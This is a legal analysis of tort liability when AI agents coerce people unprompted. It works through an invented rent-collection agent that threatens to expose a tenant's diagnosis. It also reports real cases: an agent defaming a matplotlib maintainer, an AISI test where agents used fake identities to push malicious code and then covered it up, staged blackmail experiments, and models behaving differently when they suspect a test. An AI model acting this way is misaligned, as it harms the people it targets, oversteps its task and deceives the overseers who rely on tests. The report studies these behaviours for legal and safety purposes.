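# Legal liability when a deployed AI agent coerces a person without being told to

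## The parties, the threat and the claims a victim can bring

Legal liability for coercion by an AI agent concerns who must compensate a person whom the agent has threatened, shamed or pressured when no human told it to. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps and can act through tools such as email, browsers and accounts. In the United States, liability depends mostly on tort law, the body of civil wrongs for which a victim can sue for money. RAND's *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages* explains that judges have made most of this law case by case and that it varies a good deal between states. Courts have only recently begun to hear tort suits over the large general-purpose models that drive today's agents. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, the Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan argues that negligence, meaning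 a failure to take reasonable care, is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to the companies that make these models.

A victim of coercion by an AI agent is at a disadvantage. The claims that best fit a threat require a person who intended it. Negligence does not require intent, but judges have long been reluctant to award negligence damages for distress or financial loss alone, and these are often the only harms a threat causes.

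### The rent-collection agent

This report uses one invented case throughout. A laboratory (the developer) trains a language model. A software firm (the deployer) builds the model into a rent-collection agent and sells it to landlords. A property manager (the operator) buys a subscription, connects the agent to the office mailbox and the tenants' files, and tells it to recover the arrears on a list of flats. One company can fill two of these roles, and real cases can involve more parties. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* also counts the cloud company that hosts the model among those who might share responsibility.

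One tenant on the list is two months behind on rent. Years ago, she emailed the office her diagnosis when she asked for more time after a hospital stay. The agent finds that email, takes her employer's name from her rental application, and writes to her that it will tell her employer about her condition unless she pays by Friday. Nobody at the laboratory, the software firm or the manager's office drafted, requested or saw the message before the agent sent it.

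The victim's claims depend heavily on what happens after the threat. She may pay, she may refuse and hear no more about it, or she may refuse and lose her job after the agent writes to her employer.

Her case involves spontaneous coercion. No human told the agent to make a threat, and nobody used a jailbreak, a crafted input that tricks a model into doing what its developer trained it to refuse. If the manager had typed "frighten them", the tenant could sue the manager as she would sue anyone who sends a threat, and the software's role would matter little.

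An AI agent can coerce someone without being told to because nobody writes out its steps in advance. In *Liability for AI Agents*, Maarten Herbosch (2025) contrasts modern AI systems with a vending machine, which gives a fixed response to each button, to explain that developers and deployers do not wholly predetermine what these systems do. The operator's instructions don't solve this problem. An instruction such as "recover the arrears" does not list the forbidden means. Foreseeing every scenario and writing it into the task would take an impossible amount of work, as Gabison and Xian (2025) point out in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, and operators buy agents largely to avoid that work.

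The statutes define the terms in this example differently. The European Commission's *Article 3* page gives the EU AI Act's definition of a "deployer" as anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, other than for personal purposes, which here means the property manager. The software firm and the laboratory are both "providers", and "operator" covers all three, along with importers and distributors. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers automated tools that materially influence decisions about housing, jobs, credit and similar matters. Its definition of "developer" includes any business that sells or licenses such a tool, as the software firm does, and the "deployer" is again the business that uses the tool. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026), the law takes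 effect on January 1, 2027, unless a pending challenge by the company x.AI delays it. The law may not cover rent collection, and only the state's attorney general can enforce its disclosure rules, so the tenant needs another basis for a claim.

### What she could sue for

Her lawyer would consider six claims. The elements below are the usual ones, and states differ on the details.

| Claim | What the tenant must prove | State of mind the defendant must have had |
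|---|---|---|
| Civil extortion, or intimidation in England | A wrongful threat, and a payment or other loss because she gave way to it | Intent to make her give way |
| Intentional infliction of emotional distress | Extreme and outrageous conduct that caused her severe distress | Intent to cause distress, or reckless disregard of the risk |
| Invasion of privacy | A highly offensive intrusion into her private affairs, or wide publicity for private facts | Intent, for intrusion; states differ on publicity |
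| Defamation | A false statement about her that reached someone else and harmed her reputation | At least carelessness about the truth |
| Negligence | A duty of care, a breach of it, and harm that the breach caused and that lies within the scope of liability | None beyond carelessness |
| Product liability | A product, a defect in it, and an injury of a recognized kind that the defect caused | None, though proof of some defects resembles proof of carelessness |

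Extortion looks like the obvious claim. In the California Court of Appeal's *Tran v. Nguyen* (2023), a man alleged that he had paid a former partner about $500,000 and bought her a BMW because she threatened to tell his wife about their child. The judges held that he could sue to get the money back. California's Civil Code lets a person rescind a transaction they agreed to only because of "menace", which includes a threat to injure their character. The threat can qualify even if the secret is true. Being owed the money doesn't excuse the threat either. The judges cited a 1954 decision in which a California court condemned threats of prosecution as a way of collecting debts. The tenant would still have to argue that exposing an illness injures her character, which is less obvious than with an affair.

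Even if she wins that argument, the claim gives her little. It belongs to contract law, so the California Court of Appeal allowed no damages for distress. It also requires that she paid. The California trial judge Armen Tamzarian (2024), in *Tentative Ruling*, found no binding authority for a direct suit over attempted extortion. If she did pay, she recovers only rent that she owed anyway, which the manager can presumably demand again without the threat. In New York she has no extortion claim. The court in *Minnelli v Soumayah* treated extortion as a crime that gives the victim no right to sue, although coercion can form part of other claims, such as unjust enrichment. English law has a tort of intimidation, but there too the victim must have given in, and the threatened act must be unlawful.

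Intentional infliction of emotional distress is a better fit if the victim refuses to pay and nothing more happens, because distress is then her only injury. The standard is high. The New York judges in *Nigro v Pickett* described the necessary conduct as "atrocious, and utterly intolerable in a civilized community". They revived the distress claim even though they found that the plaintiff could not sue for attempted extortion. Such a claim is less promising in California, where the judges in *Tran* upheld the dismissal of a man's distress claim because his extortion theory could not support damages for distress.

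Her privacy claim is weak in the United States, where courts generally require that private facts reach the public or a large group. One email to one employer usually doesn't meet that requirement. A claim for intrusion is also weak, because the agent only reread an email she had sent to the office herself. She would do better in Europe. English courts allow a claim for misuse of private information without wide publicity. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation and its UK counterpart, a person can claim compensation for distress caused by unlawful use of their data, and both laws give health data special protection.

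Defamation depends on what the agent writes and to whom. A message that only the tenant reads does not damage her reputation, and accurately stating her diagnosis is not defamatory because it is true. The claim becomes viable if the agent writes to her employer and falsely adds, for instance, that her illness makes her unfit for work.

### Threats that nobody intended

For most of these claims, it is hard to find a defendant with the necessary state of mind. The laboratory's staff did not know that the tenant existed, the software firm wanted a product that collects rent, and the manager wanted to be paid the rent. None of them wanted to frighten her or chose the threat as a means to an end.

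She cannot sue the agent instead, because software is not a legal person. It owns nothing, and a court cannot enter a judgment against it. It is also not an "agent" in the legal sense. As Gabison and Xian note, that relationship requires both sides to agree, and a language model cannot truly agree to anything. Scholars dispute whether a court could treat the software as having its own intent and attribute that intent to a company, which matters most for the deployer and the operator.

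She can partly avoid this problem by arguing recklessness. A manager who had already seen the agent threaten two other tenants and left it running comes close to the reckless disregard that is enough for a distress claim. The problem may also matter less in a suit to recover a payment than in her other claims, because that suit depends largely on whether she consented freely, and the manager has the money. Her lawyer could argue this from the reasoning in *Tran*, although the threat in that case came from a person who plainly meant it.

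In California, a 2025 statute, Assembly Bill 316, bars defendants from pleading as a defense that the AI acted autonomously. The statute does not relieve the tenant of proving intent if she sues for an intentional wrong, so her main claims are negligence and product liability.

### Negligence and the uses of foreseeability

To win in negligence, the tenant must show that the defendant owed her a duty of care and breached it by taking less care than a reasonable person would have taken. She must also show factual causation, which usually means that the harm would not have happened without the breach. The harm must fall within the scope of liability, also called proximate cause, and be of a kind for which courts award damages. She normally bears the burden of proof on every point. Courts consider foreseeability when deciding duty, breach and scope, but for a different purpose each time.

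Foreseeability helps determine to whom a defendant owes a duty of care. In *Donoghue v. Stevenson* (1932), the House of Lords gave the classic statement that people owe care to those so directly affected by their acts that they ought reasonably to have them in mind. An article in Lawfare applies the same idea to frontier AI developers, who owe a general duty to everyone their activities foreseeably put at risk, with or without a contract. Tenants are plainly among the people a rent-collection agent could harm. They are strangers to the laboratory, separated from it by two other businesses, but the laboratory sells its model for use on strangers. The American Law Institute, whose Restatements summarize the case law, would remove foreseeability from the duty question and consider it under the other elements of negligence, but many courts still use it to decide duty.

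For breach, foreseeability sets the size of the risk that the defendant should have weighed. Plenty of risky conduct is lawful. Negligence, in the account of Fathom, means taking an objectively unreasonable risk or leaving out a reasonable precaution. Judges often express the comparison with a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose. A defendant is careless if

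B < P × L

where B is the burden of a precaution, P is the probability of harm without it and L is the size of the loss. Suppose, with invented figures, that the rent-collection agent sends 100,000 messages a year, that one in 10,000 contains a threat like the tenant's, and that each such threat does $20,000 of harm. The expected loss is 10 × $20,000, or $200,000 a year. If a filter that catches these messages costs $50,000, a reasonable firm buys it. The value of P that counts is the one a careful firm would have estimated beforehand, and most of the argument in a real case would be about that estimate. Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025) lists what courts consult in judging reasonable care, including industry standards, academic research and guidance from policymakers.

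Scope of liability depends on how closely the harm matches the risk that made the conduct careless. Suppose the manager's only careless act was to let the agent make payments without a spending limit. That act risked lost money, so the manager could argue that harm from a threat about a diagnosis is outside the scope. The match is much closer if the careless act was to give the agent access to years of tenants' private correspondence with no check on what it sent out. The parties may also dispute how specifically the harm must have been foreseeable, as "blackmail over a diagnosis" or simply as "abusive collection messages".

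Whether the question is treated as one of duty, breach or scope affects who decides it. In American courts the judge decides duty and can end the case on that ground before trial, while breach and scope normally go to a jury. A developer would much rather argue to a judge that nobody in its position owes a duty to a distant tenant than argue to a jury that the agent's blackmail of her was unforeseeable.

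Writers disagree about how much AI agents complicate these claims. Interface warns that agents behave so unpredictably that their harms may often be unforeseeable, so it is not obvious that more care would prevent them. Herbosch thinks that scholars overstate how different AI is, and that tort law needs adjustment in places but no new foundation. Herbosch's position seems stronger, at least on foreseeability. The owner of a bad-tempered dog is liable in negligence for leaving the gate open, even if he cannot say whom it will bite or when. The tenant needs evidence that agents of this kind were known to make threats, or should have been.

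Product liability focuses on what the defendant sold rather than how the defendant behaved. Gabison and Xian list the three standard categories in American law: design defects, manufacturing defects and inadequate warnings. The tenant would probably argue that the agent's design was unsafe because nothing stopped it from using private health information as leverage, or that nobody warned the manager that it might. She need not have bought the product herself. But the claim requires a product, and Ramakrishnan reports that no state court has clearly resolved whether software is a product or a service.

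### When the only harm is distress or lost money

Even if she proves everything so far, she may still lose because of the kind of harm she suffered. The general duty of care protects people against bodily injury and property damage. For other kinds of harm, American courts recognize a duty only in narrow circumstances, and Ramakrishnan calls the result a "remedial black hole".

The exceptions for distress cover people such as a bystander who sees a close relative killed, someone put in physical danger by a careless act, or a family whose relative's body an undertaker mishandled. The relationship between a seller and a customer has rarely been enough, and the tenant is not even the software firm's customer. A New Jersey court, for example, rejected a distress claim by vegetarians after a restaurant served them meat.

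Negligence law also limits recovery for lost money. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), accountants carelessly prepared an audit report, and a lender relied on it and lost money. New York's highest court refused recovery because the accountants had no special relationship with the lender. The lender's loss was a pure economic loss, meaning a financial loss that does not flow from injury to the plaintiff's body, property or some other independent right. Ramakrishnan gives an example close to the tenant's, in which an agent told to keep an online business profitable defrauds a stranger. Under existing rules, the victim cannot recover from the developer in negligence, however careless the developer was. Ramakrishnan compares the developer to a famous stock trader whose escaped parrot squawks market tips. Anyone who trades on those tips bears any losses. Current doctrine does not distinguish between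 the two cases, although they feel nothing alike.

Under these rules, her position depends on what happens after the threat. If she pays, or refuses and hears nothing more, a negligence claim probably fails because she has no recognized injury. If she loses her job, her lost wages are pure economic loss unless she can attach them to another wrong, such as an invasion of privacy or a defamatory email. Those weaker claims therefore have a value they would not have alone. If the threat makes her physically ill, her negligence claim is stronger. The limits also affect the three defendants differently. The manager deals with her directly, so a court might find that this relationship creates a duty that the laboratory, which has no relationship with her, does not owe.

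English negligence law is also strict and requires a recognized psychiatric illness. But England's Protection from Harassment Act 1997 allows damages for anxiety, even if the defendant didn't know that the conduct amounted to harassment but ought to have known. The Act requires a course of conduct, which a series of messages might satisfy but a single message would not. The EU's new product liability directive, which applies from December 2026 and covers software, extends to medically recognized psychological harm but not to ordinary distress.

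Ramakrishnan proposes that American courts close the gap by requiring developers to take care not to release agents whose behavior would be an intentional tort or a crime if a human did it. Ramakrishnan thinks a general duty to avoid causing distress would go too far, since users attached to a chatbot could then sue when its maker retired it. The narrower duty would cover the tenant's case, because a person who sent her that message would be committing extortion in California. In support, Ramakrishnan cites developers' promises to governments to guard against such behavior, and judges' willingness to create new torts, such as those protecting privacy, when the old ones lagged behind common moral opinion. California's 2025 frontier AI statute already requires large developers to plan for extortion, but only where it would be part of a catastrophe, which means harm far greater than the rent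 at stake for one tenant.

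## What agents have done to people in use and in tests

The tenant's case is invented, but two incidents from 2026 resemble it. In February, an agent working on the open internet published an attack on a volunteer programmer who had rejected its code. In July, an agent in a British government test used fake identities to press another programmer to accept malicious code. Most of the remaining evidence comes from misbehavior evaluations, which place a model in a staged situation to see whether it acts harmfully without being told to.

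The tenant's lawyer would cite all of this to argue that the defendants should have foreseen the threat. But outsiders can't fully verify the February case, which happened in ordinary use, and the carefully recorded tests used conditions that no landlord would set up.

### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a popular Python library for drawing charts. Anyone can propose a change to its code, and a maintainer decides whether to accept it. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) recounted at the time that, in February 2026, an AI agent called MJ Rathbun proposed a small speed improvement from an account named crabby-rathbun. Shambaugh rejected the proposal, and the agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written accusing him of prejudice.

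Matplotlib had ordinary reasons for the rejection. It requires a human to take part in any new contribution because reviewing code takes up volunteers' time, Shambaugh explains in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. The maintainers had also reserved this task for beginners. Shambaugh had spent longer writing it up than it would have taken to do it, so that a newcomer could learn from it. The maintainers later decided that the improvement was too fragile to be worth having, so they would not have accepted it from anyone.

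The agent's post, about 1,100 words long, mixed what the agent had found about Shambaugh with plain factual errors. PC Gamer's *a human software engineer rejected an ai agents code change request* quotes Shambaugh's complaint that the post described a routine decision in the language of oppression. Shambaugh believes the agent was trying to damage his reputation and shame him into accepting the code. If so, this was spontaneous coercion. Unlike the tenant, however, Shambaugh received no warning, and the harm to his reputation had begun before he could respond. A lawyer might see the post as simple retaliation, which would make defamation the natural claim.

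The post persuaded people, and about a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw online took the agent's side, mostly where someone had linked directly to its blog and readers had not seen the full exchange. The news site Ars Technica then covered the story and attributed quotations to Shambaugh that it later admitted AI had fabricated. A defendant would say that this second harm was the site's fault.

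### The operator and the personality file

The person who ran the agent came forward in an anonymous statement six days after the attack. Shambaugh reprinted it in *The Operator Came Forward*, a post on his blog, The Shamblog. The operator described the project as a social experiment to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The agent ran on OpenClaw, a program released only weeks earlier for building personal agents. It had its own accounts on a machine isolated from the operator's personal data.

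The operator told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific projects, submit the fixes, blog about its work and manage its own schedule of reminders. When the agent reported a comment on its code, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". According to the operator, nobody told the agent to attack Shambaugh, and nobody read the post before it was published. After the agent passed on the angry reactions, the operator told it to "act more professional" and left it running.

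OpenClaw agents take their character from a plain text file that the operator can write and the agent can rewrite. This agent's file described it as a "scientific programming God". The file included advice to hold strong opinions, support free speech and not stand down when right, as well as the line "Don't let humans or AI bully or intimidate you." It also had a section headed "The Only Real Rule", with instructions not to be "an asshole" and not to leak private information, followed by "Everything else is fair game."

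The file doesn't mention threats or revenge, and Shambaugh found no sign of a jailbreak. He was struck most by how unremarkable the file was. That is the most important feature of the case for the legal question, because a property manager could easily write something similar for a rent-collection agent, telling it to be persistent and not to let tenants push it around, without wanting anyone threatened.

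The operator could not say when the lines about standing firm and free speech were added to the file. Some passages contain spelling mistakes that look human, while others read like AI text. If the operator wrote the combative lines, a jury could call that careless. If the agent added them itself, the operator could have been careless only in letting it revise its own character with nobody checking.

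The operator may also have lied. Shambaugh put the odds at 75% that the agent wrote and published the post without instruction or approval, 20% that the operator directed or approved it, and 5% that a human was pretending to be an AI. Several facts support the first explanation. The code, the attack and a later apology all came within one unbroken 59-hour stretch of activity, and the agent produced long, researched posts faster than a person could. It also attacked nobody else, which would be odd if someone were using it to cause trouble. But the operator is anonymous, has not published full logs and could have sent the agent messages throughout. The odds are the victim's own estimate, though he made it carefully and set out the evidence against it.

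Shambaugh thinks it makes little difference to the rest of us whether a person ordered the harassment, because easy, untraceable harassment is dangerous either way. It would make a large difference in court, just as it would matter whether the property manager had ordered the threat to the tenant.

The operator also switched between models from several providers, so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing. The public record therefore does not show whose model wrote the attack, which makes it hard to name a developer to sue. Shambaugh did not try to unmask the operator. He asked for the agent to be shut down and asked GitHub, the website where the exchange took place, to preserve the account as a public record.

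The case shows that an agent in ordinary use, with a harmless task and a mildly combative character, can probably end up attacking a named person. It does not show how often this happens, because nobody knows how many similar agents were rejected that month and did not attack anyone.

### The AISI evaluation

The July incident is much better documented. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests what new models can do before and after their release. That month it gave seven models a hacking exercise that required them to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Although this was a test and not a commercial deployment, the agents approached real people who had nothing to do with it.

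AISI ran the exercise 122 times. In 10 of those runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent went beyond the test and targeted real people or organizations on the live internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, both in a single run. Mythos 5 had 43 of the runs and overstepped in nine, or about one in five, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

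That fraction does not measure how often the model tried to manipulate people, because most of the 19 actions came from one long effort by one agent, and some of the others had no individual human target. Among the remaining runs, XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes repeated guesses at a computer's password, but also a fake payment page meant to trick visitors into downloading harmful software.

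In the worst run, Mythos 5 failed to solve the exercise by permitted means and decided that a piece of public software offered a way in. It proposed a malicious change to that software, researched the people who maintained it and invented several identities. It used these to press a maintainer to approve the change, and also emailed the maintainer. When an outside developer warned publicly that the code was malicious, the agent called the problem an "honest mistake", made a show of correcting it and tried to put the harmful part back. *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) quotes one of the agent's replies: "I don't think your warning is fair". The agent also edited its earlier posts to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. It stopped only when the run reached its length limit.

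The maintainer never approved the change, and AISI found no real-world harm. AISI credited alert people rather than any technical barrier, and said that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided.

The agent used deception and social pressure rather than threats like the rent-collection agent's, and the person it pressured had no secret at stake. A maintainer who sued would also struggle to show a recognized injury, for the same reasons that would defeat many of the tenant's claims. Still, nobody had asked the agent to deceive or pressure anyone. AISI concluded that the agent did so as a by-product of pursuing its task, and said this was the first time AISI had seen such behavior so clearly in the real world without specific prompting.

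Several features of the test made the behavior more likely. AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against dangerous hacking, because it wanted to measure the most the models could do. In some runs, the instructions mistakenly prohibited the intended solution, leaving the agent almost no legitimate way to succeed. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because AISI assumed that models with safety training would not need that instruction. But the mistaken instructions do not fully explain what happened, because in some runs an agent overstepped even though it had everything it needed to solve the exercise properly.

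AISI warned that it could not say how likely such behavior was in other settings, and it had no clear indication of similar activity outside tests. A defendant would cite that warning. The tenant's lawyer would reply that work often involves difficult tasks with few permitted ways to do them, such as collecting rent from a tenant who has no money.

Neither Shambaugh's posts nor AISI's report mentions a lawsuit by anyone whom the agents pressured. That does not rule one out.

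### Telling the model that the target was real

During the July test, Mythos 5 called the people it was targeting "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. An obvious defense is that the model might have left them alone if it had understood that they were real. AISI and Anthropic both examined this possibility and published their findings on October 23, 2026.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes how AISI's researchers replayed the incident in a simulation. During long tasks, an agent's software periodically replaces the record of its earlier work with a summary, to stay within the limit on how much text the model can process at once. The researchers took the summary from just before the model submitted its malicious change and rewrote it. They removed misleading words such as "persona", then added up to 16 pieces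 of information that stated or suggested that the maintainer was a real person with no link to the test, and that the model was on the real internet. The model continued from the new summary for up to 50 turns, while another AI system simulated the outside world's responses.

With all 16 additions, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs. The researchers then added a section that explicitly told it not to attack, and it still did so in 3 of another 25 runs. The instruction clearly helped, but with so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 31%. The researchers note that a real operator would normally put such a limit in the main instructions, where a model might give it more weight than in a summary of past work.

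When the researchers paused the task and asked the model directly, it usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds, once the summary contained about four of the additions. In the runs where it then continued the task, it kept attacking, so the attacks were not simply a failure to understand. Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked, but several other models from Anthropic and OpenAI showed the same gap between what they said and what they did. For some, the gap nearly vanished when the researchers reworded the question.

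This finding matters for anyone who tests an agent before selling it. A software firm might ask its rent-collection agent whether it is acceptable to threaten a tenant with exposure, and the agent might correctly say no. The firm would learn very little from that answer about what the agent will do after a tenant has ignored forty emails. To find out, it would need to watch the agent collect rent.

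Järviniemi and colleagues also studied the reasons Mythos 5 gave when it insisted that the maintainer was fictional. Many of these reasons were poor. For example, it often pointed out that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers keep such files. In the answers the researchers examined, the clearly invalid reasons always favored the conclusion that let the task continue. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training had rewarded models for reaching convenient conclusions, but they didn't have enough information about Anthropic's training to confirm this.

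Poor reasoning of this kind could also defeat a safeguard. Anthropic found that one of its monitoring systems would probably have missed a separate incident because the model's explanation made its conduct look acceptable. A filter on the rent-collection agent would have the same problem if it evaluated messages by the agent's stated reasons. A filter that checked only the message to the tenant would work better, since a threat to reveal a diagnosis looks bad whatever the explanation.

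The replays begin in the middle of an attack, so they measure whether a model stops but not how often it starts one. To study how often models start attacks, the AISI team built 100 other simulated hacking exercises. Each began with a summary of failed attempts, and the researchers recorded how far each model went against outsiders. The table shows the share of runs in which a model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main reason found in its written reasoning when it did not.

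| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
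| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The last column is as important as the rates. GPT-5.5 never delivered an attack, but mostly because something blocked it, so it might have delivered one if given an easier opportunity. Counting only the final step also misses some of the conduct toward people. Opus 4.8 rarely tried to deliver malicious code, yet it created a fake identity in 27% of its runs and tried to influence a human reviewer in 6%. Many of its runs ended early because it ran out of space, so those figures could be too low.

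Anthropic's own replays gave similar results. Newer models began the attack far less often than Mythos 5, Constantin reports. XenoSpectrum adds that models that recognized the harm early attacked less, but that attacks hardly ever stopped once they had started. If that holds for other kinds of pressure, a manager who waits for complaints before checking an agent's messages will usually be too late.

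All of these exercises involved hacking, and the AISI researchers say they have no evidence on how far the results carry over to other work. The exercises are still relevant to the tenant, though a debt collector would deny it, because the behavior that matters, pressing on at a stranger's expense when the permitted methods fail, does not depend on the subject of the task. But nobody could apply the 60% for Mythos 5 to rent collection.

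### Blackmail in staged tests

The main evidence of threats in the strict sense is older. In May 2025, Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 4 had often resorted to blackmail in a staged scenario. The disclosure was in the model's system card, the document a developer issues with a model to report its tests. A month later, in *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic reported a larger set of experiments on 16 models from several developers.

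In the best-known experiment, the model managed email for a fictional company, with instructions to promote American industrial competitiveness. The emails it read showed that an executive planned to shut it down that afternoon and was having an affair. Nobody suggested that it use the affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs, while GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta each did so in 80% and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

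The researchers varied the setup to find the cause. Some models resorted to blackmail when they faced replacement, even though the company's goals matched their own, and some misbehaved when their goals conflicted with the company's, even though nobody was threatening to replace them. Instructions not to endanger people or use personal affairs as leverage reduced the blackmail but did not end it. In one comparison, the rate fell from 96% to 37%.

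The method closely resembles the one in the tenant's case, and after June 2025 a developer could hardly claim that no one had thought of it. That doesn't settle whether such publications change what counts as foreseeable in law.

The model's motive in the experiment is less similar to the rent-collection agent's. The model faced being replaced or having its goal defeated, while the agent only has a tenant who has not paid. The designers also left the model few other ways to prevent this and placed the affair where it would easily notice it. They acknowledged both points and said at the time that they knew of no such behavior in real deployments. High rates in a scenario built to provoke blackmail show that a model is capable of choosing it, but they are a poor guide to how often it would do so across thousands of routine emails about overdue rent.

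The models in those experiments are also well over a year old, and Anthropic has since described how it trained the behavior away. *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026) compares several kinds of training. Training a model on examples of an AI behaving well in situations much like the tests reduced its rate of misconduct only from 22% to 15%. When the researchers rewrote the examples so that the AI also explained the values behind its choice, the rate fell to 3%. Examples in which a human user faced the ethical dilemma and the AI gave advice worked about as well, although they looked quite different from the tests. In a further experiment, training on documents about Claude's intended character and stories about well-behaved AIs reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%.

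Anthropic reported that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, had scored zero on the blackmail test. This progress helps a developer show that it took care. It also helps the tenant, because if one developer can remove most of this behavior through training, a rival that has not done so will find it hard to argue that no reasonable precaution existed.

A good score on blackmail tests does not show that a model will avoid other forms of pressure. Mythos 5 came out in June 2026, a month after Anthropic described these methods. By late July, it was inventing identities to wear down a maintainer.

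### Models that recognize tests

Models also increasingly detect when they are in a staged test, which is a problem for almost every result from such tests. In the 2025 experiments, the researchers sorted the runs of Claude Opus 4 by whether its written reasoning said the situation was real or a test. The model blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it said the situation was real, compared with 6.5% where it said it was in a test. The researchers did not control which runs fell into which group, so the comparison does not prove that this difference in reasoning caused the difference in blackmail, but it suggests that test results can make a model look safer than it is.

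A model that believes its whole environment is fake may also look more dangerous in tests, because it may see no harm in attacking a person who does not exist. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of AISI's simulated exercises that the results it was receiving were fabricated, which makes its 32% in the table hard to interpret. A court should not dismiss such results entirely, because Mythos 5 also described its target as simulated in the July incident, and the target was a real person. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to treat misconduct as important evidence even when a model says it is in a simulation. They also cite an OpenAI report that one of its models showed signs of this belief in 0.76% of the company's internal traffic, where the work was real.

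Anthropic suggests that improved training may have contributed to the better behavior of newer Claude models, but AISI cannot rule out that the models behaved well because they suspected they were being tested. In 2% of the exercises, Mythos 5 raised the possibility that its conduct was being tested. The newer models did so much more often. Both explanations could be partly right, and the published results do not distinguish between them.

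Researchers can use interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings, to look for suspicion of being tested that the model never writes down. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports Anthropic's figures from such a tool. In 43% of the test transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, the model internally treated the situation as a test and this shaped a real choice. The figure was 32% for Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic has not estimated how much this awareness changes the model's behavior, or in which direction. Without that estimate, outsiders cannot tell how far to discount a good test score.

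Even if a model never recognized a test, harm in ordinary use can be far too rare for any of these tests to detect. Claude Opus 5.5 delivered no attack in 300 runs. As a rule of thumb, when an event has not occurred in *n* independent trials, its true rate is probably below 3/*n*, which here is 1%. In the invented rent-collection example, one message in 10,000 contained a threat. That rate is a hundred times lower than 1%, but it still produced ten threats a year. To show with the same confidence that the rate was below one in 10,000, a tester would need about 30,000 runs without a threat, under conditions that resembled real rent collection. The software firm or the manager could estimate the rate better by reviewing the messages the agent actually sends.

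## The case for holding the developer liable in negligence

A firm that reviews its agent's messages protects only its own tenants. The laboratory that trained the model can make threats rarer in every agent built on it, before any of them contacts a tenant. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence should be the main rule for deciding when a laboratory is liable for failing to do this.

### Why negligence, and why the laboratory

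The argument starts from how general these models are. The same model may write software for one customer, answer medical questions for another and collect rent for a third. Most scholars of AI liability would replace negligence with a more specialized rule, but Ramakrishnan points out that much of their work dealt with single-purpose systems such as self-driving cars. A general duty of reasonable care applies to whatever a model ends up doing. It also applies when a laboratory uses a model in-house and sells nothing, a case product liability does not cover.

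Ramakrishnan also thinks negligence takes better account of the good that models do. A laboratory earns only part of the value its models create, so if it had to pay for every harm, however careful it had been, it would have reason to hold back useful abilities. For example, a laboratory that had to pay for every overdose that followed its model's answers about safe doses of a common medicine would train the model to say very little. It could let the model answer if it were liable only for unjustified choices. Similarly, a laboratory that had to pay for every upset debtor might train its models to refuse all debt collection, including the polite reminders that help people avoid eviction.

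The laboratory is the natural defendant because it has the most control over how the model behaves. It selects the training data and methods, and it may write a document describing the conduct it wants and use that document to help generate more training data. In the Consumer Finance Monitor interview *AI Liability Comes Into Focus* (2026), New York University law professor Mark Geistfeld explains that businesses building on a model cannot redo its basic training. Some can train it further for a particular job, but responsibility for the underlying model has to stay with the laboratory. The laboratory has also usually tested the model far more than any customer could. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that leading laboratories are often in the best position to bear primary responsibility, though companies that host or deploy a model may deserve a share when their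 choices contribute to the harm.

### What a careless laboratory does

To win, the tenant must identify something that a reasonable laboratory would have done differently. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that plaintiffs will probably have to show negligence in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards, because courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on a technology they consider useful.

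Testing is probably the easiest place to look for negligence. A laboratory might have only asked its model whether blackmail is wrong and received the right answer. The UK AI Security Institute's replays showed that such an answer predicts little about what a model will do, so a careful laboratory would also watch the model work through long tasks in which the permitted methods fail. Lawsuits over chatbots already include claims about rushed testing. The family of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, alleges that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety evaluation into a week to launch a model one day before a Google release. Ramakrishnan quotes OpenAI's response that it tested the model thoroughly before and after release and took reasonable steps to make it safe.

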